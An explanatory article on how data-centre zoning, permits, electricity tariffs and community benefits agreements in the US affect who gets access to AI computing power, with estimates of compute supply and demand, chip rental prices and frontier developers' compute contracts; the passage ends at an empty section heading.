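# Who gets AI computing power: data-centre permits, cost rules and public-interest access

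## How does a data centre's approval affect who can use advanced AI?

A data centre's approval affects access to advanced AI indirectly, through how much computing power exists and which firms can afford to build it. Advanced AI runs on specialised chips housed in data centres, which are buildings that hold computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. A company that wants to build a large one usually has to get the land zoned for it, obtain environmental permits and agree terms with an electric utility. Those decisions determine whether the computing power gets built, where, and at what cost, but rarely who may use it. The owner of the chips decides who may use them, mostly through rental contracts, and a company that rents them divides the capacity between its own research and its customers.

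### Compute, tokens and megawatts

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It is measured in chips, hours of chip time or arithmetic operations. Training builds a model, and training the most capable models can occupy tens of thousands of processors for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are pieces of text often no longer than a word, and providers measure and price use by the token.

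Unlike most internet services, AI requires computation for each token. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, explained in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that a person who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much to serve. A flat monthly fee therefore cannot cover unlimited use, so subscriptions come with limits.

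Training and inference also compete for the same chips. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half for inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. A new data centre's chips may therefore go towards the next model without giving more people access to the current one.

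A data centre's size is usually measured in megawatts (MW), a rate of electricity use. About 100 MW will supply 80,000 American households, according to the South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), and 100 MW is also one common threshold for calling a data centre "hyperscale". *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a guide for the US Congress, uses a much lower threshold of 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet. A hyperscaler is one of the few companies that own very large cloud data centres and either rent out the computing or use it themselves. The term normally covers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and sometimes Oracle.

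Megawatt figures for data centres may cover only the computing hardware ("IT power") or the whole site. Epoch AI puts the whole-site figure 20 to 50% above IT power for the large AI facilities it tracks. Lawson and colleagues report a higher overhead for data centres in general, with cooling alone using about 40% of the electricity. Both kinds of figure usually describe capacity, and actual use is lower.

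### From farmland to an answered request

The campus that Amazon is building near New Carlisle, Indiana, shows where public bodies' involvement in the process begins and ends. In November 2026 it was the largest operating AI data centre in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), with about 1,037 MW of IT power. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

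A government can lower the price of building a data centre as well as raise it. In *At Amazon's biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*, Weise and Metz reported that a subsidiary of the utility American Electric Power suggested in 2023 that Amazon look at farmland west of South Bend that was already zoned for industry. Amazon owned the land by early 2024. St. Joseph County approved the campus that August by 7 votes to 2, as Data Center Dynamics reported in *St. Joseph County leaders approve $11bn Amazon data center in Indiana*, and granted tax breaks along with the approval. Weise and Metz wrote that the county's tax breaks could be worth $4 billion over 35 years, and an advocacy group estimated a separate state sales-tax break at about the same amount.

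In December 2025 the same county council voted 7–2 against rezoning 1,000 acres nearby, where another developer wanted to put up 14 buildings, each the size of a football stadium. According to Parrott (2025), in *Council denies rezoning for data center near New Carlisle*, the developer had paid for television advertisements and made a strong case on tax revenue. It had also offered written commitments, according to ABC57's *Packed hearing as County Council votes no to rezone major data center*. About 70 people spoke against the plan. Residents repeatedly raised worries about water, energy demand and the loss of a small town's character, according to ABC57's *Public pressure succeeds as County Council votes against rezoning in 10-hour meeting*.

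A council may approve land for a data centre without knowing who will use the computers. When St. Joseph County officials voted 8–1 to convert almost 640 acres of farmland to industrial use for a planned data centre, the reported buyer was a shell company called Razor5. Neither Amazon nor the council had confirmed a link between Amazon and Razor5, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Indiana council votes to turn agricultural land into data center campus*.

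Zoning decides whether a data centre may be built on a site, while environmental regulators more often approve a project with conditions. Amazon needs a state air permit for the generators at New Carlisle, and the permit limits what it may install. WVPE (2026) reported that in June 2026 the state found two of the generators were larger than it had approved, but took no legal action. Amazon has also applied for a water-quality certification to fill 4.94 acres of wetland, and proposes to create 10.2 acres in return.

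Each of these reviews is narrow by law. The state can consider only comments about water quality when it decides on the certification, according to the Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Public Notice* (2026). For the air permit, the department's *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026) refers residents with complaints about zoning, odour or noise to their local officials. Neither process gives residents a place to argue that a local university should get some of the computing time.

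A data centre also needs electricity. Most buy it from the local utility, though some contract with a particular power plant or build their own. If the utility finds that a new customer would endanger supply at peak hours, the customer has to wait for new equipment. The utility and its state regulator also set the price. Indiana Michigan Power, which serves the area, reached a settlement with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and consumer groups on terms for new or expanded sites of at least 70 MW. According to Utility Dive, the terms include a contract of at least 12 years and a fee for leaving early. Utility Dive later reported that the state regulator had approved the settlement with one change. An advocate's estimate in Route Fifty's *Ratepayer advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company* (2024) puts the minimum bill for a 1,000 MW customer under the settlement at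 $332 million a year, however little power it uses, which is nearly twice the previous minimum.

Local approvals play no further part once the owner installs chips. Amazon put nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips into the first seven buildings, all for training and running Anthropic's AI model, Claude, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025). National governments sometimes intervene over chips, as the United States does by restricting exports of advanced ones to China. But none of the Indiana approvals covered Amazon's choice of tenant.

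By October 2026, 18 buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that they hold the equivalent of 818,000 Nvidia H100s, an AI chip commonly used as a unit of computing power. Another 14 buildings should bring the site to 1,925 MW and 1,746,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. On those numbers, the new buildings will have about a third more computing power per megawatt than the existing ones, because their chips will be newer. A permit or tariff based on megawatts therefore does not fix the amount of AI a site can run.

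The last step is the user's request, such as asking Claude to summarise a contract. Anthropic's software breaks the text into tokens and sends them to chips running the finished model, which generates the answer token by token. The chips may be in Indiana or elsewhere, since Anthropic also rents from Google and SpaceX. Anthropic sets the price and the limits on use. In March 2026 some of its heaviest users found that they were using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, and Anthropic told subscribers that their allowances would run down faster at peak times. Anthropic needed no permit for this decision about who gets how much advanced AI.

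### Owning, renting and using

"Access to AI" can mean three quite different things, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

| Kind of access | What it allows | A measure that could widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Owning compute | Deciding what the chips do and who may rent them | Grid-connection terms that smaller developers can afford |
| Renting compute | Training and running models of one's own choice, for as long as the contract lasts | Grants or credits for researchers to spend on cloud computing |
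| Using a model that someone else runs | Sending requests and getting answers, at the provider's price and within its limits | Subsidised subscriptions, or more capacity for inference |

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even some leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership. Using a model is by far the most common kind of access, with around a billion people using OpenAI's products alone.

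The New Carlisle approvals widened access to AI much more for some groups than for others. Amazon came to own more computing power, and Anthropic came to rent more. People who use Claude may have gained higher limits or better models, depending on how Anthropic divided the new capacity. A university that wanted to rent chips at the site gained nothing directly, because Amazon built the campus for a single customer. The university might still benefit if Anthropic's move there freed capacity elsewhere, but the approvals did not guarantee this.

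A hospital that wants help drafting letters needs only a subscription to a model, but a laboratory that wants to train its own model on protein data needs access to the chips themselves. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) argues that universities can't afford to buy enough chips or to rent them in large numbers. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, solve only part of the problem. They spare a research group the cost of training a model from scratch, but the group still has to own or rent hardware to run it.

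### The levers, and the simpler alternatives

Councils and legislatures wrote most current data-centre rules to protect electricity bills, water supplies and neighbours, so any effect on access to AI is mostly a side effect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments, reviewed 42 local measures and found concerns about noise, water use and household utility rates throughout. Most of the state bills in the same review dealt with who pays for power, water and grid equipment. Mondaq's *Navigating the Challenges of Data Center Growth Part III*, a law firm's overview, likewise found that much new policy at every level of government centres on energy affordability.

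Approval conditions are the oldest of the available policy tools. A local government can issue a conditional use permit, which lets a project go ahead only if it meets stated terms. It can also sign a community benefits agreement, a contract in which the developer promises money, services or limits on harm. In principle, those services could include computing time.

Cost rules determine how much a data centre pays for its electricity and for the equipment that delivers it. The main one is the large-load tariff, which sets a utility's prices and contract terms for very large customers. The Indiana settlement is an example. Such a tariff protects other ratepayers (the households and businesses that pay the utility's regulated prices), but it can also influence which companies can build data centres.

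Reserved or priority access is the only measure that directly addresses the use of compute. Reserved access would keep a fixed share of a facility's compute for public-interest users, meaning those whose work serves the public more than private profit, such as universities, hospitals, charities and public agencies. Priority access would instead put these users first in line when capacity ran short. Governments already give researchers compute through public programmes, which rely on state-funded machines and donations from companies. Requiring private data centres to provide access would go further.

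The alternative to all of these is to build without conditions. Supporters expect more data centres to increase the supply of compute and eventually lower prices for everyone. The US federal government leans this way. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* describes the Trump administration's approach as deregulatory, which leaves most of the detailed rules to states and localities.

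The other simple policy is a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to new approvals or construction. Fourteen of the 42 local measures that the Federation of American Scientists reviewed were moratoria, usually intended to give a council time to write permanent rules. In July 2026 New York's governor ordered the first statewide halt to data-centre permits.

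## How scarce is AI computing power, and who gets it now?

AI computing power is scarce enough that the companies selling it ration it, and renting it became more expensive in 2026. The size of the shortage is much less certain because no one publishes a count of the world's AI capacity or of the requests it has to meet. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla (May 2026), is the most detailed attempt to estimate both. It estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing about 10-fold.

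### How many tokens the chips can produce

Emberson and Sevilla estimated how fast the world's newest chips, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, could run Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.6 was then the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index. About 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s existed at the end of 2025, and together they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that the chips sit in racks of 72 and that each user wants at least 35 tokens of output a second.

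A language model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole input at once, limited by the speed of the chips' arithmetic. It then produces the answer one token at a time. For every token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) from memory again, so memory speed is usually the limit. Serving many users together lets them share each fetch. With 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request, each extra user raises a GB200 rack's total output up to about 870 users. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit and more users only slow everyone's answers.

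Real systems run below their rated speeds, so Emberson and Sevilla calibrated their model against 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, the previous version. The model fit best when it assumed the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. This cut the estimate for one GB200 rack from more than 600,000 output tokens a second to about 400,000. The 1.9 million GB200s would fill about 26,000 racks and produce around 10.6 billion tokens a second. Adding the faster GB300s brings the total to about 20 billion.

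But the figure of 20 billion is for short requests. With 128,000 tokens of input, as when an AI agent works through a large body of code, the same chips produce only about 500 million output tokens a second, a fortieth as many. The world could therefore have plenty of capacity for chat and too little for agents.

### How many tokens people want

The evidence on demand is weaker. Google has said it processes 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, and the newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at around 5 billion. Those counts very likely include input as well as output. If eight in nine tokens are input, as Emberson and Sevilla assumed for Google, the worldwide total is under 600 million output tokens a second. The chips in the estimate could produce that many with a model as large as Kimi K2.6, at least for short and medium-length requests.

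Emberson and Sevilla's higher figures are based on the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees reportedly used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day. About 14 million software engineers worldwide use AI daily. If all of them used it as heavily as those at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. At the longest request length, the chips could meet an eighth of the upper figure. This demand might appear if habits spread, but nobody has observed it yet.

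Emberson and Sevilla call their estimates "highly uncertain" and give several reasons:

- They don't know how large the models behind today's tokens are. The tenfold growth comes from raw counts at Google and across all providers. If small, cheap models account for most of it, demand for chips is growing more slowly than demand for tokens.
- Prices changed over the period, which affects how much people use.
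- Better efficiency works in both directions, since it lets small models replace large ones but also makes AI worth using for more tasks.
- The designs of closed models such as GPT-5.5 are secret and may differ from Kimi's.
- Before calibration, their model overestimated the speed of the benchmark runs by a factor of five on average, though by less at high speeds.

The supply figure also counts every chip as serving users, although developers spend much of their compute on research. But it leaves out the roughly 60% of the world's AI compute that is not in these two chips, which partly offsets the first error. The absolute numbers for supply and demand are too uncertain to rely on heavily. The gap between their growth rates is more useful, even if the true gap is smaller.

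### A worked example

If capacity today is 2.5 times demand, and capacity keeps growing at the estimated 3.4-fold a year and demand at the estimated tenfold, demand would catch up with capacity in about 10 months. Taking today's demand as 1, capacity after *t* years is 2.5 × 3.4^*t* and demand is 10^*t*. The two are equal when (10 ÷ 3.4)^*t* = 2.5, so *t* = ln 2.5 ÷ ln 2.94, or 0.85 years.

| Months from now | Capacity | Demand |
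|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 8.5 | 10.0 |

If the world's AI data-centre capacity doubled overnight, to five times demand, demand would overtake it in about 18 months. That is less than eight months later than without the doubling. Slower growth in demand would make a bigger difference: if demand grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, the original capacity, 2.5 times demand, would be enough for more than two years.

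People can't use more tokens than chips produce, so when demand exceeds capacity, providers raise prices or set limits until use fits capacity. A shortage should therefore show up in the prices people pay and the requests providers refuse.

### Prices in autumn 2026

Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some providers were still raising prices in the autumn. Nebius, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, raised its on-demand hourly rates for four chip models by 17 to 21% from 1 October, Scott (2026) reported in the *Foreign Policy Journal*.

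By late November Nvidia's B200 chip cost an estimated $9.52 an hour to rent and the newer B300 $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Because the B200 price rose that week while the B300 price fell, these figures are a better guide to price levels than to the trend.

The answer also depends on whether one looks at advertised or actual prices. For the older H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour in mid-October, 29% above an index of actual transactions. A small buyer with no negotiated contract probably pays closer to the advertised rate.

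Supply is slow to respond because each company in the chain fears building too much. Compute researcher Lennart Heim told Scientific American that a chip factory has to run at about 80% of capacity to survive, so manufacturers won't build just because an AI company hopes for growth. Gas turbine makers had seen a decade of flat demand before data centres needed many more turbines. Memory makers lack the specialised factory space to expand production.

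Money is less obviously the constraint on computing power. The hyperscalers' capital spending reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was on course for $770 billion over the year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Approving a data centre sooner does not produce more computing power where chips or memory are the bottleneck.

### Price and quotas

Businesses that build on a model usually pay by the token. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6 in spring 2026, and OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI. Most individuals instead pay a monthly fee and run into a usage limit. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* (2026), the British writer James O'Malley described how the $20-a-month version of ChatGPT stopped answering for hours or even days once the allowance ran out. OpenAI offered five times the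 usage for $100 a month, which he could not comfortably afford.

O'Malley is one heavy user, and most people use far less. Still, the case shows that a quota can act as a price, since five times the usage costs five times the money. O'Malley argues that this will become a serious source of inequality if people come to need AI agents as they now need smartphones. That depends on how much computing power an ordinary person would need, which no one knows yet.

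Heim told Scientific American that AI companies have so far preferred limits to higher prices, so that everyone can use the product. Some of these limits are hard to see. ChatGPT's automatic mode selects a model for each question and can send easy questions to a cheaper one. Anthropic made a smaller model the default and blocked some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Subscribers may get less computation for the same fee.

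Peak-hour quotas, like the ones Anthropic introduced in March, instead get some customers to wait until the evening. Training runs around the clock, but requests from users peak when people are awake, so spreading those requests out lets a provider serve more customers with the same chips. The quotas are hardest on users who can't choose their hours, such as a clinic that sees patients during the day.

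### Long contracts

The largest buyers reserve capacity long before anyone else can rent it. The best-documented example is Anthropic's deal for Colossus, the data-centre complex in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI built and SpaceX now owns. SpaceX disclosed the terms on 20 May 2026 in the filing for its stock-market listing, and Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, reproduces the passage. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months while capacity came online. Bloomberg (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion.

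SpaceX's final prospectus in June put the capacity at about 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). At the full monthly rate, that is about $5.27 per chip per hour for a mix of older and newer chips.

Those terms are already out of date. Anthropic's listing document, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. As quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, it gives a total of up to $120.5 billion, and about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. The agreements have long terms but bind the companies only for months, because either company can end them on 90 days' notice after fixed periods that run to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

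In June, SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers "given the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity". It had an incentive to say so because it was arguing that its business did not depend on Anthropic. But Anthropic later agreed to pay for much more capacity, which suggests that the shortage was real.

The SpaceX deal is only part of what Anthropic has signed. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, also reported that the company plans its own data centres. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. That total and Forlini's figure of up to $567 billion presumably count different obligations.

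Much of this capacity does not exist yet. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), $213.8 billion of the spending is in arrangements that either side may be able to end, or that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals. Anthropic expected only $4.3 billion of it to fall due by the end of September 2027. When demand exceeds its long-term capacity, Anthropic buys more expensive short-term compute, on which it spent $5.0 billion in a single quarter. Universities and start-ups that rent by the hour compete in the same market.

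Long contracts also carry a risk that small buyers can't take. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its cloud bills continue. A company that reserves compute on this scale has to be able to keep paying those bills if its customers leave. Few public-interest users could sign such a contract, even at the same price per chip.

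### Research or customers

Developers also ration their own compute between research and customers. Heim cited reports in Scientific American that about 60% of leading developers' compute went to research and development, somewhat more than the half OpenAI devoted to it in 2025. SpaceX faces the same choice at Colossus, where it trains its Grok models on some chips and rents out others.

Google and Meta can also use their AI chips in older businesses. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which rents out chips and serves Google's own models to companies. Its research lab, Google DeepMind, shares the rest with products such as recommender systems, which choose what to show each user. Epoch AI reports outside estimates that Meta split its AI chips about evenly in mid-2025 between frontier AI and recommending posts and advertisements. Some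 proposals for a pause would try to move compute from research to customers.

### What share the frontier developers use

The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reaches that figure by adding up estimates for each company, which it describes as more tentative than its usual data.

OpenAI had disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips, or 10 to 15% of the compute then running in the world. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million H100-equivalents, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together, the three had 20 to 30% of the world's compute. The labs inside Google and Meta add roughly 15%, based on a rough guess that each uses half of its parent's chips.

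Some of the uncertainty comes from the world total. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. About 16 million were running by then if installation takes three months, but only 12 million if it takes six, which would make the frontier developers' share larger.

The remainder is already in use for recommender systems, open-weight models, image and audio generators, scientific models and the work of smaller AI companies. Universities also get their computing power from it.

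This balance may not last. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. If two developers with a combined 20% of the total kept growing at those relative rates, they would double their share in two and a half years and have around 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, and the growth could stop much sooner if chip production can't keep up. Shares can also shift without new data centres. When Anthropic rented the whole of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents passed from one frontier developer to another that was growing faster.

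### Do cheaper models solve the problem?

People often reply that scarcity at the frontier hardly matters because today's best capabilities will soon be cheap. Emberson and Sevilla accept a version of this argument. They expect everyday users to move to smaller models if computing power runs short, and those models to catch up quickly with today's frontier.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a combined index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and by 3 December it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days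 behind. The comparison leaves out models that companies use privately, so open-weight models are probably further behind the true frontier.

Other methods mostly give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident, so the longer lag may be closer to what users find on unfamiliar work.

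For many users, a delay of three to ten months is trivial. Mozilla found that open and closed models can both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. The delay matters more when users compete with someone who has the newest model, as start-ups and security teams often do. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up". If so, people who rely on open models will never have frontier access, even as those models improve.

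Open-weight models also need substantial hardware. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters and takes up some 500 gigabytes even when compressed, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. The capacity estimate of 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second was for serving this model. Free weights do remove the developer's profit margin and let a hospital keep its data on its own machines. Mozilla calculated in September that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model at 60% of the price. That saving is useful to a public agency but far from enough to make access universal.

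So the reply works for tasks that stay the same, because a fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. It works much less well for long agentic jobs, which use so many tokens that even an efficient model can be expensive, or for anyone who needs the best model available now.

Access to some models would stay restricted even if compute were plentiful, because developers and governments worry about what the models can do. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had seen since it began testing. The institute argues that because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, defenders who can use the closed models have time to prepare before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*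 estimates that lag at six to seven months. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing certain closed models for such risks, but it reportedly does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Another data centre would not help a hospital security team that is refused a model on these grounds, because the team needs the developer's permission.

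## What can local and state approvals demand, and who can enforce it?

A local government can demand money, noise and water limits, and regular reports from a data-centre developer, as long as it has the legal power to refuse the project. There is much less evidence on whether it can hold the developer, or a later owner, to those terms for 20 years. In the first systematic comparison of data-centre agreements, none gave anyone access to compute.

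### By right, by rezoning or by permit

American localities control data centres mainly through zoning, which divides land into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. How much a locality can ask for depends on its zoning rules for the site.

If the zoning code already allows data centres on a site, the developer can build "by right". Officials check the plans against written standards, such as height limits, and have to approve a project that meets them. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants to slow data-centre building, says in its guide *Local Interventions* that by-right approval prevents a local government from attaching conditions.

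If the zoning code doesn't allow data centres on the land, the developer can ask the council to rezone it. The council can refuse to change the law for that site for broad reasons, as St. Joseph County did in December 2025. But once the council rezones the land for industry, a data centre there may be allowed by right, so the council has to settle any terms before it votes.

A developer needs a conditional use permit in districts where the code allows data centres only with individual approval. The developer applies, residents speak at a public hearing, and a board or council decides whether to approve the project and on what terms. It can revoke the permit later if the owner breaks those terms.

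Suppose a county wants a developer to pay $10 million into a community fund. If the developer can build by right, it can decline and start work anyway. If it needs a conditional permit, the county can refuse or postpone approval, so the developer has a reason to negotiate. But the developer can also look elsewhere, and the US Constitution restricts conditions that have little to do with a project's effects.

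Many zoning codes don't mention data centres, so a data centre may fit into an existing category that needs no special permit. Local governments have been closing this gap quickly. Of the 42 local measures that the Federation of American Scientists collected from 24 states, 33 dated from 2026 and only two from 2024. Twenty-three were zoning ordinances. Nine ordinances defined "data centre" for the first time, and several, including those in Fairfax and Loudoun counties in Virginia, replaced building by right with case-by-case approval. The collection is not exhaustive, so it shows what localities are trying more reliably than how many have acted.

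A local government that refuses a data centre can be sued and end up accepting it on negotiated terms. In September 2025 a township board in Saline, Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data centre. The developer immediately sued, accusing the township of illegally excluding a lawful land use. The two sides settled, and the project went ahead on 250 acres. According to the AI Now Institute, the developer agreed to pay $14 million for farmland preservation, community investment and fire services, and to set up a fund for restoring the land if the data centre closes.

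### One county's conditions

Mercer County's *Data Center Ordinance* (2026), from rural North Dakota, shows what a conditional permit can cover. The text is dated 24 June 2026 and still has blanks where references to other sections belong, so it appears to be a draft.

The ordinance requires a conditional use permit for a data centre in the county's industrial district. It defines a "small" data centre as one that needs 10 to 50 MW of electricity and a "large" one as needing more than 51 MW, so a 50.5 MW facility fits neither class. All buildings and phases on a site count as one project, so a developer can't avoid review by splitting a campus into smaller projects.

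The application list has 38 numbered items. The developer has to state the site's maximum electricity demand, average and peak water use, water sources and cooling technology. The developer also has to provide a noise study and list every property owner within a mile. For a large data centre, the county also asks for an environmental review, estimates of jobs and tax revenue, and a consultation with the state's historic preservation office.

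In Mercer County, noise sources at the site must be at least half a mile from the nearest home, school, place of worship or public park, and further if the noise limits require it. The AI Now Institute says the strongest residential setback it had found for data centres was 500 feet, in Tempe, Arizona. Mercer County's distance is about five times as long, although the two places measure it differently.

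Under the ordinance's electricity condition, a developer that buys grid power must submit a letter from the utility confirming that a binding agreement reserves enough capacity and that the utility's prices are designed to recover the cost of serving the site. The county has to accept the letter as conclusive, and the ordinance gives it no authority over the utility's rates. The county can therefore check that a contract exists, but not whether other customers will pay part of that cost.

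The strongest conditions apply after the data centre opens. Each year the owner must report its electricity use and its plans. It needs an amended permit to exceed the approved maximum demand, to change the cooling in a way that raises peak water or power use, or to expand any approved building by more than 5%. Each amendment gives the county another chance to negotiate. The owner can still replace old chips with faster ones without an amendment if the site stays within its approved demand.

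Owners who break the rules face fines of an unstated amount or orders to correct the problem. If an owner ignores an order, the county suspends operations. The owner must remove a data centre that stands idle for 12 months and restore the land, unless they submit a plan to reopen it. The county commissioners set the size of the bond or other guarantee that the owner must provide for the removal and restoration.

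The ordinance also makes the permit conditional on a separate development agreement, which the county can use to secure "community benefits". The ordinance contains nothing about who will use the computers.

### What ten agreements exchange

An ordinance applies to every project that fits its definition, and residents can comment before it passes. A community benefits agreement covers one project, often with less public input, but it can include commitments that a zoning code can't. Local officials told the Federation of American Scientists that they needed both, because an agreement can't fill a gap in the zoning code.

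Community benefit agreements for data centres are hard to find. *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that only one was public in the summer of 2026, between Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and the developers of two AI campuses. Researchers found the others through news reports and public-records requests. Most had names such as "development agreement". The September study compares ten agreements, although its summary line still gives the number as eight. It lists all ten as executed, but its entry on St. Louis, Missouri, refers to a final agreement still to come.

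Six of them show the range of terms:

| Place | What the developer promised | What the developer received |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million for a foundation and a clean-energy fund; at most 20,000 gallons of water a day | No tax break in the agreement |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16 million for infrastructure, environmental justice and inclusion | No tax break |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million for a community fund over the life of the project | A 70% tax rebate for 20 years, worth an estimated $529 million |
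| Festus, Missouri | $40 million over ten years, plus $5 million for a fire station | No tax on equipment for five years, then reductions of 95% and 75% until year 25 |
| El Paso, Texas | $800 million of investment and 50 jobs | City and county incentives worth up to $550 million over all phases |
| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million for schools, parks, training and other projects | A freeze on zoning rules during construction |

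Nine of the ten agreements deal with taxes and eight with financial contributions, but only six cover water and five cover noise. The payments can be small compared with the tax breaks. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a community fund should receive at least as much as the developer saves through an abatement, so a saving of $90 a year for ten years would call for at least $900. Cedar Rapids falls far short of this, because the rebate is worth about 29 times the $18 million fund.

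The test assumes the developer would have come without the tax break. If the developer would otherwise have built elsewhere, Cedar Rapids is better off with the deal, since the city expects the project to generate up to $1 billion in property taxes before the rebate. One local official told the researchers that incentives are necessary to attract data centres. The agreements in Lancaster and St. Louis suggest they aren't always necessary, though two cities are a small sample. States give up revenue too, with ten each losing more than $100 million a year through sales-tax exemptions for data centres, according to Tech Policy Press' *Community benefits from a hyperscale data center are a mighty tall order*.

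Warrenton, Missouri, a city of 8,429 people, will issue $85 billion in bonds under its data-centre agreement, or about $10 million per resident. The city will legally own the data centre's equipment and lease it back, which exempts the equipment from property tax. The developer will pay most local taxing bodies a quarter of what it would otherwise owe. Companies' lease payments normally cover bonds of this type, so the $85 billion is a better guide to the value of the untaxed equipment than to the city's debts.

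Jobs are a smaller part of these deals. Lancaster expects 150 employees, and Cedar Rapids requires at least 15 per phase. In Warrenton, the developer owes extra payments if it creates fewer than 70 jobs or pays too little. In El Paso, the developer loses part of its tax rebate if it misses its target of 50 jobs. The study lists these terms but wrongly concludes that none of the agreements contains binding job requirements.

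### No one has asked for compute

None of the ten agreements, as the Federation of American Scientists describes them, gives a university, hospital, public agency or resident any computing time. The study sorts their terms into 15 subjects, including taxes, noise, lighting and electronic waste, but none covers access to computing power. Its account of the 42 local measures doesn't mention any requirement to provide computing time either.

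This suggests that computing time is rarely if ever part of the negotiation, even where a developer is willing to pay tens of millions of dollars. A deal that includes computing time could still exist, since most agreements are secret and the study found only ten.

One likely reason is that the people negotiating don't control the chips. The AI Now Institute notes that some developers apply for permits before they have a tenant. A company that owns only the building can't promise time on a future tenant's computers. Local officials also have more pressing things to ask for, such as a fire engine, and the researchers who might want computing time often live elsewhere.

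A city that wanted compute could use its payment to rent some. At the $2.74 an hour that buyers were paying for an H100 in October, Cedar Rapids' $18 million would rent about 750 chips for a year, not counting staff and storage. That would be useful to a university, and the city could rent the chips anywhere. Renting would not protect the university from later price rises, though a reserved share of the data centre might.

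### What makes a promise enforceable

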